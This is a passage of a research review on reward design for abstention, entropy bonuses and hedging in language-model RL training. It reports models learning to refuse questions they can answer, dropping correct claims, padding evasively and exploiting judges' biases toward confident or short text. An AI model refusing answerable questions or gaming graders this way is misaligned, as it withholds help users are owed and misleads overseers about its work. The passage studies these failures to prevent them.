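Resampling doesn't get the model to answer again either. When the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals and provide no training signal. Some training methods discard such groups and draw new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that the reward's expected effect per sampled response stays the same. The model reaches the same state in fewer updates, but each update needs more samples.

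### Refusing questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on a full language model by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions with a threshold of 0.82. The model got 15–35% of its attempts right on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% right on the rest. Its first token had to be either an answer symbol or a refusal symbol, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer. Their training method did not divide by the standard deviation, so that normalisation could not have caused any collapse.

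In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions held out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002.

A *forced-answer test* checked whether Qwen was refusing because training had damaged its knowledge. With the refusal symbol blocked, Qwen answered each question 256 times. Its average accuracy stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. In each run, accuracy on at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the threshold at every check, even at the lower end of a 95% confidence bound. Qwen was therefore withholding correct answers, whereas GPT-5-mini had mostly withheld errors on SimpleQA.

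Che and colleagues ran a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only and kept the KL penalty and the random numbers the same. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the reward signal from the hard questions had closed the gate on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions was exactly zero and the KL gradient was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

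There was also a single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. From the start, this model answered only about half of the questions it could answer when offered the option of refusing. Its answer probability collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, its median answer probability on the easy questions was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65 because it was still refusing many of them. The late escape fits the theory, although one run is little evidence of how long escape usually takes.

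These experiments show that the mechanism can operate in a real language model. They don't show how often it does, because Che and colleagues built the question mixture to meet the first condition. Both models also come from the same family, and a forced choice between two symbols is simpler than a refusal in the model's own words.

### When other models collapsed and when they didn't

In an independent experiment, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for refusing. Models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and received 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected score than refusing when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than (1 + r)/2. Before training, and without the option of refusing, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% of the questions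 right and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5%.

| Reward for refusing | Break-even accuracy | Granite refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's refusals jumped as soon as the break-even point passed its starting accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above the break-even point in every run, and it never collapsed into refusing everything. This is the pattern the first condition predicts, though the test set had only about 100 questions. At r = 0, Granite was still partly selective about what it refused, answering 15% of the questions correctly and 6% incorrectly, but at r = 0.3 it answered none.

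The same experiments also produced the opposite failure, in which the model never refused. This happened when Granite was trained with r = −0.25 on open-ended mathematics problems. It had almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any refusals to reinforce. After Jha and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of abstention, it refused 96% of the problems with r = 0.

The best-known success with this kind of reward is *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B with λ = 1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to consult. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model refused selectively, abstaining on 84.5% of a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, but on only 2.7% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gains were less clear-cut without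 documents. Across four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct ones also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. At λ = 1, there is no larger penalty for normalisation to remove, and a model with retrieved documents may be right often enough that answering everything doesn't lose points. They add that where answering everything does lose points, average reward would also rise in a collapsing run.

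One variant that Wei and colleagues tried is harder to explain. They gave a reward of 0.5 for each refusal, which creates the same incentives as λ = 3 and puts the threshold at 0.75. The version trained to answer almost everything got only 60.3% right, so refusing everything should have earned more than answering everything. Yet the model refused just 33.7% of the questions. The first condition held and λ was effectively above 1, so neither of the first two explanations applies. The model may have avoided blanket refusal because retrieved documents give it much more information about each question than the single limited signal in the theory, but nobody has tested this.

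Whether a model ends up refusing everything also depends on its skill when training starts. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they trained it from scratch and added a reward of just 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of the time and got nothing right. Without the refusal reward, the same model learned to answer 49% of the questions correctly. The reward had therefore stopped it from learning the skill, even though it made refusing worthwhile only below p = 0.05. When the model was first fine-tuned on 5,000 search demonstrations, it did not collapse. Even with a refusal reward of 0.80, it refused only 44% of questions, although its accuracy without that reward was just 55%. As in the CRAG variant that rewarded refusals,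 meeting the first condition was not enough to cause collapse.

### Making the refusal reward depend on the question

Instead of keeping the reward for refusing fixed, a developer can lower it on questions the model can answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates each question's difficulty from the group of responses that GRPO already samples. It adds 1 − 2p to the normalised score of every refusal, where p is the fraction of attempted answers that were right. The adjustment is +1 if all the attempts failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded.

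They apply it after normalisation because, if they changed the reward itself, a bonus for refusing a hard question would raise the group's average and weaken the signal from the rare correct answers. When they tried changing the reward, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

The final method beat the plain λ = 1 reward at abstaining on 17 of 31 test sets, with about the same accuracy. This is weak evidence of improvement, because 17 is little more than half and the result comes from a single run of 20 steps on 656 questions. The method also makes no adjustment when a group contains no attempted answers, so it might help prevent total refusal but couldn't correct a model that already refuses everything.

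*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses labels instead of estimates. About 30% of its training questions are unanswerable, for example because a necessary quantity is missing. On these, a refusal earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly identifies what is missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. Ignoring a small reward for correct formatting, a model that refused everything would average between −0.61 and −0.40, which is worse than getting everything wrong.

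Liang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model went from refusing 9.4% of unanswerable questions to refusing 68.1%. On answerable questions, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2% and mistaken refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4%. When they removed the penalty for mistaken refusals, these rose to 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%. The penalty reduces over-refusal, but it requires someone to label which questions are answerable, and those labels don't account for what the model knows. If an answerable question is too hard for the model, a wrong guess loses no points while "I don't know" loses one, so the model again has an incentive to guess.

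Zhang and colleagues adjust the reward for refusing according to the question's difficulty and the current refusal rate. They first measure how often a model that never abstains solves each question, and give a larger reward for refusing the questions it seldom solves. During training, they compare the share of refusals in each batch with an expected share. If the share is too high, they lower the reward, down to −1 if the whole batch refuses, so that even a wrong answer becomes preferable. If it is too low, they raise the reward.

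Refusal rates settled within 20 to 30 steps. In training from scratch, where the fixed reward of 0.05 produced 99.9% refusals, the best adaptive version refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. This is the most direct evidence that adapting the reward can prevent collapse, because the fixed reward failed on the same task with the same starting model. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

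If a model doesn't collapse into refusing everything under a fixed reward, making the reward adaptive helps only a little. A fixed reward of 0.20 gave 23.9% refusals and 48.8% accuracy, while an adaptive reward gave 22.5% refusals and 50.9% accuracy. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of task.

### Leaving refusal until deployment

Che and colleagues propose to fix this by removing refusal from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence. Its reward combines a correctness term with a Brier term, as Damani and colleagues introduced, and correctness counts twice as much as the Brier term. The system withholds answers only at deployment, when their confidence is below Chow's threshold.

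The Brier term moves the report with a gradient of 2(p − c), which has no factor that vanishes at low confidence. If the model reports c = 0 on a question with p = 0.9, the gradient is 1.8 and the report moves up. The developer can also change λ later by moving the threshold, without retraining. In simulations with λ = 4.5 and a strong internal signal, this design earned 0.194 points per question out of a possible 0.199, while training with a refusal action earned 0. Making the Brier score flat below the threshold removed this advantage, because the model then had no gradient there. With a threshold of 0.75, the learned confidence stopped at 0.7499.

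On the questions where Qwen2.5-1.5B had refused everything, coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7B run ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05. Neither model collapsed into refusing everything, but their stated confidences may not have been informative. A forecaster who always stated the average accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21 for the 1.5B model and 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.06 for the 7B model. If the accuracies and Brier scores cover the same questions, the models' confidences scored about the same as that constant.

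Also, the confidence came from a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, not from anything the model wrote. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that a model states in words. They regard the probe as the weak point, because before training it cleared only 47% of a group of questions on which the model was right more than 90% of the time.

Other work supports separating the estimate of correctness from the decision to abstain. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, at each token of a solution, the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops when the estimate falls below a threshold set by the operator. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the system withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were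 correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. The language model receives no reward for refusing, so training can't push it to refuse everything. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes a related design in which the model learns to output calibrated probabilities and abstains below a threshold set by the user.

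## What happens when the entropy of the output is itself rewarded?

A small entropy bonus can keep a model's outputs varied during training, but if its coefficient τ is slightly larger, near-random text can score highest, even on questions the model could answer.

### Why designers reward entropy

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce a model's entropy. When a token earns an above-average reward, the update makes it likelier, which narrows the distribution if the token was already likely and widens it if the token was unlikely. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the balance between narrowing and widening depends on how strongly tokens' log-probabilities correlate with their rewards. Models are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. According to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise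 Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this is why entropy falls even under GRPO, where the above-average and below-average rewards in each group cancel out.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the entropy, so a model with no entropy left stops learning, even if it hasn't found the best answers. Petrenko and colleagues found that models that kept more entropy during training tended to have higher test accuracy.

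Designers of image classifiers had an older reason to reward entropy. Training with the logarithmic score makes classifiers overconfident by pushing the probability of the labelled class towards 1. The *confidence penalty* counters this by subtracting τ times the entropy from the training loss, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus. *Label smoothing* changes the labels instead. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

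Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Entropy Regularizing Activation* that label smoothing treats every example alike. If a classifier can be right 99% of the time on an easy group of images, smoothing lowers its confidence on them to about 0.89. But the smoothed target still rises and falls with the true probability, so the classifier becomes mildly underconfident rather than giving every example the same hedged confidence.

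### How a small change in the coefficient produces random text

The entropy bonus doesn't depend on whether the answer the model favors is right. A model that puts 99% of its probability on the right answer gains as much entropy by spreading it out as one that puts 99% on a wrong answer. Only the reward for being right discourages the first model from doing this.

Suppose the answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 150,000. One token earns 1, the rest earn 0, and the model has learned which is which. If π(a) is the probability of token a and r(a) its reward, the model maximises

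sum of π(a)r(a) − τ × sum of π(a) ln π(a).

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one token to another gains nothing, so r(a) − τ ln π(a) must be the same for every token. This makes π(a) proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). The correct token therefore has a weight of exp(1/τ), and the wrong tokens have a combined weight of 149,999.

| τ | Weight of the correct token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
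| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.97% |
| 0.08 | 268,000 | 64% |
| 0.10 | 22,000 | 13% |

Doubling the entropy coefficient τ takes the model from near-certainty to being wrong most of the time on a question it can answer. At τ = 0.10, choosing uniformly among all tokens earns a bonus of 1.19, while always giving the right answer earns 1. As τ grows, the optimal output distribution approaches uniform.

The confidence penalty is less fragile. With 150,000 classes and τ = 0.10, the best classifier still gives the labelled class a probability of 76%. This is because the logarithmic score falls faster and faster as that probability drops, whereas the expected reward in reinforcement learning falls at a constant rate.

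Longer answers make τ harder to choose. If the designer sums the bonus over all tokens but gives the reward only once, then at τ = 0.05 the optimal policy gives the correct answer 99.97% of the time when it is one token long, but only 2% of the time when it is two tokens long. Averaging the bonus over the tokens avoids this but makes the switch from right to wrong answers more abrupt as τ rises. If the only correct answer is 1,000 tokens long, the optimal policy is almost certain to be right at τ = 0.083 and almost certain to be wrong at τ = 0.085.

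Real questions can usually be answered in many acceptable wordings, which makes the problem less severe. If 15 of the 150,000 tokens were correct, their combined probability at τ = 0.10 would be 69% instead of 13%. In Shen's simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus similarly improved learning when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

### What happened in training runs

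Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magistral*, a report on Mistral's first reasoning model, list the entropy bonus among the methods that didn't work. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two datasets with the same bonus coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only mathematics, but rose far too high when the data also included code.

The formula suggests a possible reason, though they didn't test it. The right token's probability depends on the gap in expected reward between it and the other tokens. If a wrong token lowers the expected reward by only 0.5 instead of 1, the right token's probability at τ = 0.05 drops from 99.97% to 13%. Datasets differ in how much each token affects the reward, so a coefficient that is harmless on one can do serious damage on another.

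Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes failed runs that show the same problem within a single task. Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions using a search tool. Without an entropy bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. With a large bonus, the output became incoherent.

Verma concludes that an entropy bonus applied to every token has no stable setting, because its strength is fixed while the pressure towards low entropy changes during training. The reasoning is plausible, but the conclusion rests on only two runs. Verma also gives conflicting accounts of the run with the smaller bonus, writing in one summary that the entropy collapse returned and in the other that entropy exploded more slowly.

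Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, attribute the instability to the size of the vocabulary. Of the 152,064 tokens available to Qwen2.5-7B, fewer than five on average have a probability above one in a million. Entropy rises fastest when probability moves to the rarest tokens, which almost never fit the text. The bonus applies at every step of a reasoning trace that may be thousands of tokens long, and one wrong token can disrupt everything after it. With a bonus coefficient of 0.05, their model's output distribution degraded towards uniform.

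A run may also look healthy for hundreds of steps before its entropy explodes. The push towards the wrong tokens is weak while they hold little probability, because of the same fading factor that disabled the bonus during abstention collapse. In the one-token example at τ = 0.10, the push is about 40 times stronger when the wrong tokens hold 10% of the probability than when they hold 0.1%. In one of Shen's runs with a fixed bonus, entropy was steady early on and began to swing wildly after step 200.

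### Clamped and adaptive bonuses

Shen's remedy, *AEnt*, changes the bonus in two ways. It clamps the entropy calculation to the more probable tokens, leaving out the bottom quarter or third of the vocabulary. It also adapts the coefficient, lowering τ when entropy rises above a chosen band and raising it when entropy falls below. Shen compared it with plain GRPO and with a fixed bonus on six mathematics benchmarks, which give these average scores:

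| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with a fixed bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

The fixed bonus did no harm here, but it barely helped. AEnt's gains are also modest, and all the figures are somewhat inflated because Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its test score.

The adaptive coefficient is probably the main reason entropy doesn't explode. Removing a third of 150,000 tokens leaves 100,000, and in the one-token example this raises the correct token's probability at τ = 0.10 only from 13% to 18%. Keeping just the 20 most probable tokens would raise it to 99.9%. Shen's comparison also supports this, because entropy still exploded and the answers filled with repeated reasoning when the clamp was used with a constant coefficient. Adapting the coefficient prevented both problems, with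 similar test scores.

Hu and colleagues modify the entropy bonus in a method called *Info-GRPO*, which adds a random number to the prompt for half of the sampled answers. It rewards entropy on the plain prompts at half weight and penalises entropy on the numbered ones. If the model ignores the numbers, the net effect is a penalty on entropy, so uniformly random text would lose reward. The model gains reward by giving a different but confident answer for each number.

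Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Info-GRPO beat GRPO by between 2.9 and 4.0 percentage points on three models, but by only 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. A model could still collect the bonus by producing uniformly random text on plain prompts and confident text on numbered ones. This may be hard to learn when the prompts differ by one short phrase, but a model that did learn it would produce random text after training, when it answers plain prompts.

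### Entropy floors and targets

An entropy floor penalises a model only when its entropy falls below the floor, so the model gains nothing by raising entropy above it. In the one-token example, a model can meet a floor of 0.5 while keeping 97% of its probability on the correct token, however strong the penalty is. *PAEC* (2026) sets such a floor at a fraction of the model's entropy over the first few updates.

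Li and colleagues' method, *Entrocraft*, controls entropy by filtering the answers the model trains on, without a bonus or penalty. When entropy is too low, it drops the above-average answers, and when entropy is too high, it drops the below-average ones. A target entropy that declined slowly and linearly worked best. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and training kept improving for up to four times as long.

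An entropy floor can still do harm if it applies to every token. If each token has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of writing 100 tokens without an error is about 5%. Kang and colleagues warn that forcing high entropy everywhere can corrupt a whole response, because most tokens in ordinary language are nearly determined by what comes before. They therefore control the average entropy of only the top 20% of tokens, where the text could go several ways. Accuracy rose relative to their baseline by 37.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and by 9.0% on AIME 2024. Each competition has only 30 problems, so solving a few more changes these percentages a lot.

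In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that where to encourage entropy matters as well as how much, and note that some projects get strong results with an entropy bonus and others without one. *Policy Split* (2026) trains a model with a normal mode and a separate high-entropy mode for exploration. On Qwen3-1.7B, either raising or lowering the normal mode's entropy made its answers worse.

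### Changing the limits on each update

GRPO limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, typically to about 20% above or below its old value. A token at 1% can then rise only to about 1.2%, which holds back rare but useful choices. Raising only the upper limit lets these tokens gain more probability in each round. Rastogi and colleagues adjusted it by hand between 26% and 28%. Entropy held steady on mathematics and declined on mathematics plus code, where the entropy bonus had made it explode. Because the method doesn't reward entropy, it can't make random text the best-scoring behaviour.

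A higher limit may not prevent collapse, however. In Verma's search agent, it only delayed the collapse. Petrenko and colleagues found that a rounding error can also undo the benefit of a higher limit. When software stores log-probabilities in a common 16-bit format, increases in a token's probability look larger than they are, so tokens reach the limit too early and entropy falls. They solve this by keeping the log-probabilities at full precision.

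Verma had more success with *Clip-Cov*, which blocks updates on the few tokens where high probability and high reward most strongly coincide. Entropy stabilized, then fell slowly from 0.73 to about 0.64. That run also used a different reward from the earlier ones, so Clip-Cov may not be the only cause of the improvement. Steady entropy doesn't guarantee better answers. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov, the model averaged 39.3% on their benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for plain GRPO.

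### Varied text can still claim certainty

Token entropy measures how much the text varies between samples, not how much uncertainty the text expresses. If a model outputs "certainly Paris" half the time and "certainly Lyon" the other half, its entropy is 0.69 nats, though every answer expresses certainty. If a model gives one fixed answer to each question and always adds "confidence 0.6", its entropy is zero. Yang and colleagues observe that a model can word a solution in many ways while following the same strategy, so high entropy may not even mean that the answers differ.

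If the stated confidence c is part of the output, the entropy bonus makes it noisy. Suppose the Brier score sets the reward for c and the model can choose any value on a fine scale. By the same derivation as before, the best distribution of c is proportional to exp(−(c − p)²/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus. This is a bell curve around the true chance p with a standard deviation of √(τ/2). At τ = 0.05 the standard deviation is 0.16, so a model with a true chance of 0.6 would often report 0.45 or 0.75 for the same answer. At τ = 0.002 it is only 0.03. A designer who wants varied reasoning but a steady confidence report can leave the confidence tokens out of the bonus.

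## How does vague wording earn reward in free text, and does penalising it help?

A model that writes in sentences can avoid mistakes without refusing to answer or stating a probability. When it describes a photograph, it can write that a car is "possibly red" or "red or brown", or it can leave the car out. A judge that counts false statements, usually a second language model, may find none in any of these descriptions.

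### Claims made, hedged and omitted

Suppose a photograph contains ten things worth mentioning, and the model has a 0.95 chance of being right about each of six and a 0.5 chance about each of the other four. Suppose also that the judge never marks a hedged claim as wrong. The last column of the table applies a penalty of 1 for each error, 0.5 for each omission and 0.2 for each hedge.

| Caption | Expected errors | Score for errors only | Score with all charges |
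|---|---|---|---|
| States all ten | 2.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| States six, hedges four | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| States six, omits four | 0.3 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Hedges all ten | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Mentions nothing | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |

A reader would want the caption that states six claims outright and hedges four others. If the objective penalises only errors, this caption scores no better than one that omits the four hedged claims, and worse than a fully hedged or empty caption. Penalising omissions rules out the empty caption, but the fully hedged one still scores highest, so the objective must also penalise hedging.

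Hedging a claim reduces the reward by μ, and stating it as fact reduces the reward by 1 − p on average, so the model should state a claim when p is above 1 − μ. At μ = 0.2, it hedges only the four doubtful claims. Above μ = 0.5, hedging those four reduces the reward more than stating them as facts or leaving them out, so the penalty discourages the model from expressing doubt that the reader ought to know about.

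### Long answers with fewer claims

Developers often grade long answers by splitting them into claims and checking each one. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information.

That deduction is too small to keep answers long. If each claim has a 97% chance of being correct, an answer with 20 claims has a 54% chance of having no errors, and one with five claims has an 86% chance. Cutting 15 claims gains 0.32 and loses at most 0.2.

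Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct shows what Qwen3-4B gave up in training:

| Benchmark | Correct claims per answer, before → after | Wrong claims per answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FActScore | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

On FActScore, where most of the original claims were false, the shorter answers were clearly better. On the other two benchmarks, the model removed about three correct claims for every wrong one.

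Wang and colleagues tried two countermeasures. The first rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but it barely raised the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the ratio of new claims to original claims. It lengthened the answers, but their accuracy was the lowest of all the variants on all three benchmarks.

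A reward for detail can also produce padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that, when asked who Leon Wildes is, answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Every claim in such an answer is true, but the answer evades the question just as a string of qualifiers would.

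Their basic reward is F/(T + 1) for an answer with F correct claims out of T. They add 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but this also discourages very short answers, since an answer with one claim earns 0.5 and an answer with ten earns 0.91 if every claim is correct. This may be why detail didn't fall when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on precision alone. They then added terms for detail and for relevance, where a judge compares the answer with the original model's.

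| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail improved both factual measures but made the answers less useful. Adding a reward for relevance instead lowered precision slightly and produced answers that the judge preferred to the original model's. *GPT-4o* made these final comparisons and a smaller model supplied the training reward, so the gain isn't limited to the judge used in training, but no people rated the answers.

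*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets omission more narrowly, by rewarding the model for covering a checklist of facts that the starting model expressed and that proved correct. The model therefore loses reward for omitting facts it had already learned, but not for omitting facts it never learned.

### A penalty on hedging phrases

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports omission and hedging in image captioning and tests a penalty aimed at hedging. In the experiments, a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model was trained to write long captions, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge.

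In the baseline runs, the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. It was instructed to penalise hedging where the image was clear, but also to penalise hallucinations (claims that the image doesn't support) more than omissions. The reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts. On a public captioning benchmark, the score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 37.0 when the judge had a reference caption, and to 31.1 when it didn't.

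Part of the problem is that judges detect errors more easily than omissions. Gemini found 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had human-written references, but only 0.44 in the same captions without them.

The new method replaces the single score with a list of differences. The judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and records any error on either side with a weight of 1, 1.25 or 1.6 according to severity. If there are D differences, and the weighted errors add up to E for the model and E_ref for the reference, then

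R = 1/2 − (E − E_ref)/(3.2 × D).

For example, with five differences, one severe error by the model and two medium errors in the reference give a reward of 0.56. A second version of the reward ignores the reference's errors.

The judge's instructions make "A or B" or "possibly A" an error when the image clearly settles the matter, and excuse it when the image is ambiguous. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because full marks would favour short and non-committal captions. The method then multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with the number of hedging phrases, n:

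R × exp(−μ × max(0, n − n_free)).

The free quota, n_free, is one hedge per 90 words, rounded down. With μ = 0.1, each hedge over the quota removes about 9.5% of the remaining reward. A 270-word caption with eight hedges is five over its quota and keeps 61% of its reward.

The ablation compares the method with and without this factor. The first three rows come from 160 images with human-written captions, and the last from a validation set of 3,000.

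| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases, as a share of words | 1.75% | 0.89% |
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Errors in excess of the reference caption's | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The penalty halved the hedging but showed little sign of improving the captions. Across all 160 images, the captions had about 13 fewer hallucinations and six more missing facts, differences that could be due to chance. Surprisingly, the error gap on the larger set widened by almost a third. The judge counts needless hedges as errors, so removing them should have narrowed the gap. The model may have replaced some hedges with definite claims that were wrong, though separate training runs can also differ by this much.

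The severity weights had a far larger effect. Moving from equal weights to the steepest weights tested cut hallucinations from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption and raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92.

### What a phrase list misses, and what it suppresses

The list covers qualifiers such as "possibly" and "appears", approximations such as "about", alternatives such as "red or brown", and admissions such as "hard to tell". It doesn't cover imprecise wording, so a model can write "a vehicle" for a blue van or "several people" for seven without increasing n. Catching this is left to the judge, whose instructions treat some imprecision as an error, such as "several Chinese characters" for legible text. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that models may learn hedges outside the list.

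A model can also hedge by adding content. *CoRe* (2026) describes a system for rewriting video search queries that learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The relevance model that set its reward gave higher scores for overlapping keywords, and the videos users clicked covered more of these meanings than the ones they ignored, so the extra clauses raised the reward. A search for words of doubt would not detect this kind of hedging.

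A trained model could replace the fixed list. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. A small model trained on these ratings had a typical error of about 7 points, compared with 17 for GPT-5 using an earlier method's prompt. The researchers had discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, which makes the task easier. A policy trained against this model could also learn to use wordings that the model misjudges.

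The list also counts hedges that the image justifies. The judge does not penalise "possibly" when a sign is too blurred to read, but the multiplier treats justified and unjustified hedges alike, so justified hedges avoid the penalty only if the caption stays within the number of hedges it is allowed. A photograph with five blurred signs may justify more hedges than a 200-word caption is allowed.

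How strongly the penalty discourages honest doubt depends on D. Near R = 0.5, a hedge over the quota lowers the reward by about 0.048. A severe error lowers it by 1/(2D), which is 0.1 with five differences and 0.05 with ten. If the judge doesn't count a hedged claim as an error when it is wrong, hedging a doubtful claim beats stating it only when p is below 0.52 with five differences, or below 0.05 with ten. With ten differences, omitting the detail lowers the reward even less, by about 0.039 if the judge treats the omission as a medium error and not at all if the judge misses it. A model over its quota would then do best to omit the detail, which would fit the slight rise in missing facts.

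### Judges that prefer confident wording

Other rewards encourage confidence rather than hedging. Many developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that such reward models favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. When identical responses were given different confidence scores, the reward models gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, both for responses that people had chosen and for ones they had rejected.

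Leng and colleagues tested two remedies. One adds confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that it learns to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusts each reward by how much it differs from a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B while task performance stayed similar.

Language models acting as judges have a related bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested marked down answers that expressed doubt, even when the doubt had no bearing on whether the answer was correct. Adding a hedging penalty to a reward with this bias would punish doubt twice, so a designer needs to know whether the existing reward already favours or penalises hedging before adding a penalty.

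Current models mostly hedge too little when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key reference removed, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers, with rates from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones, but only weakly (AUROC 0.56). Removing the reference raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. Yet the models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often on the incomplete questions than on the full ones (27.3% against 22.3%), and that difference could be due to chance.

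These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely and coded "likely" in the same category as a plain statement. Instructions can make a large difference. When Tao and colleagues asked models to hedge if uncertain, the AUROC of Qwen3-235B's wording on SimpleQA rose from 0.51 to 0.70, with abstentions counted as zero confidence. GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.76 to 0.81, but reached only 0.60 on another question set, NQ-Open.

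A general penalty on hedging would work poorly for models like these, which need to hedge more when they are wrong and less when they are right.

### Matching each hedge to measured confidence

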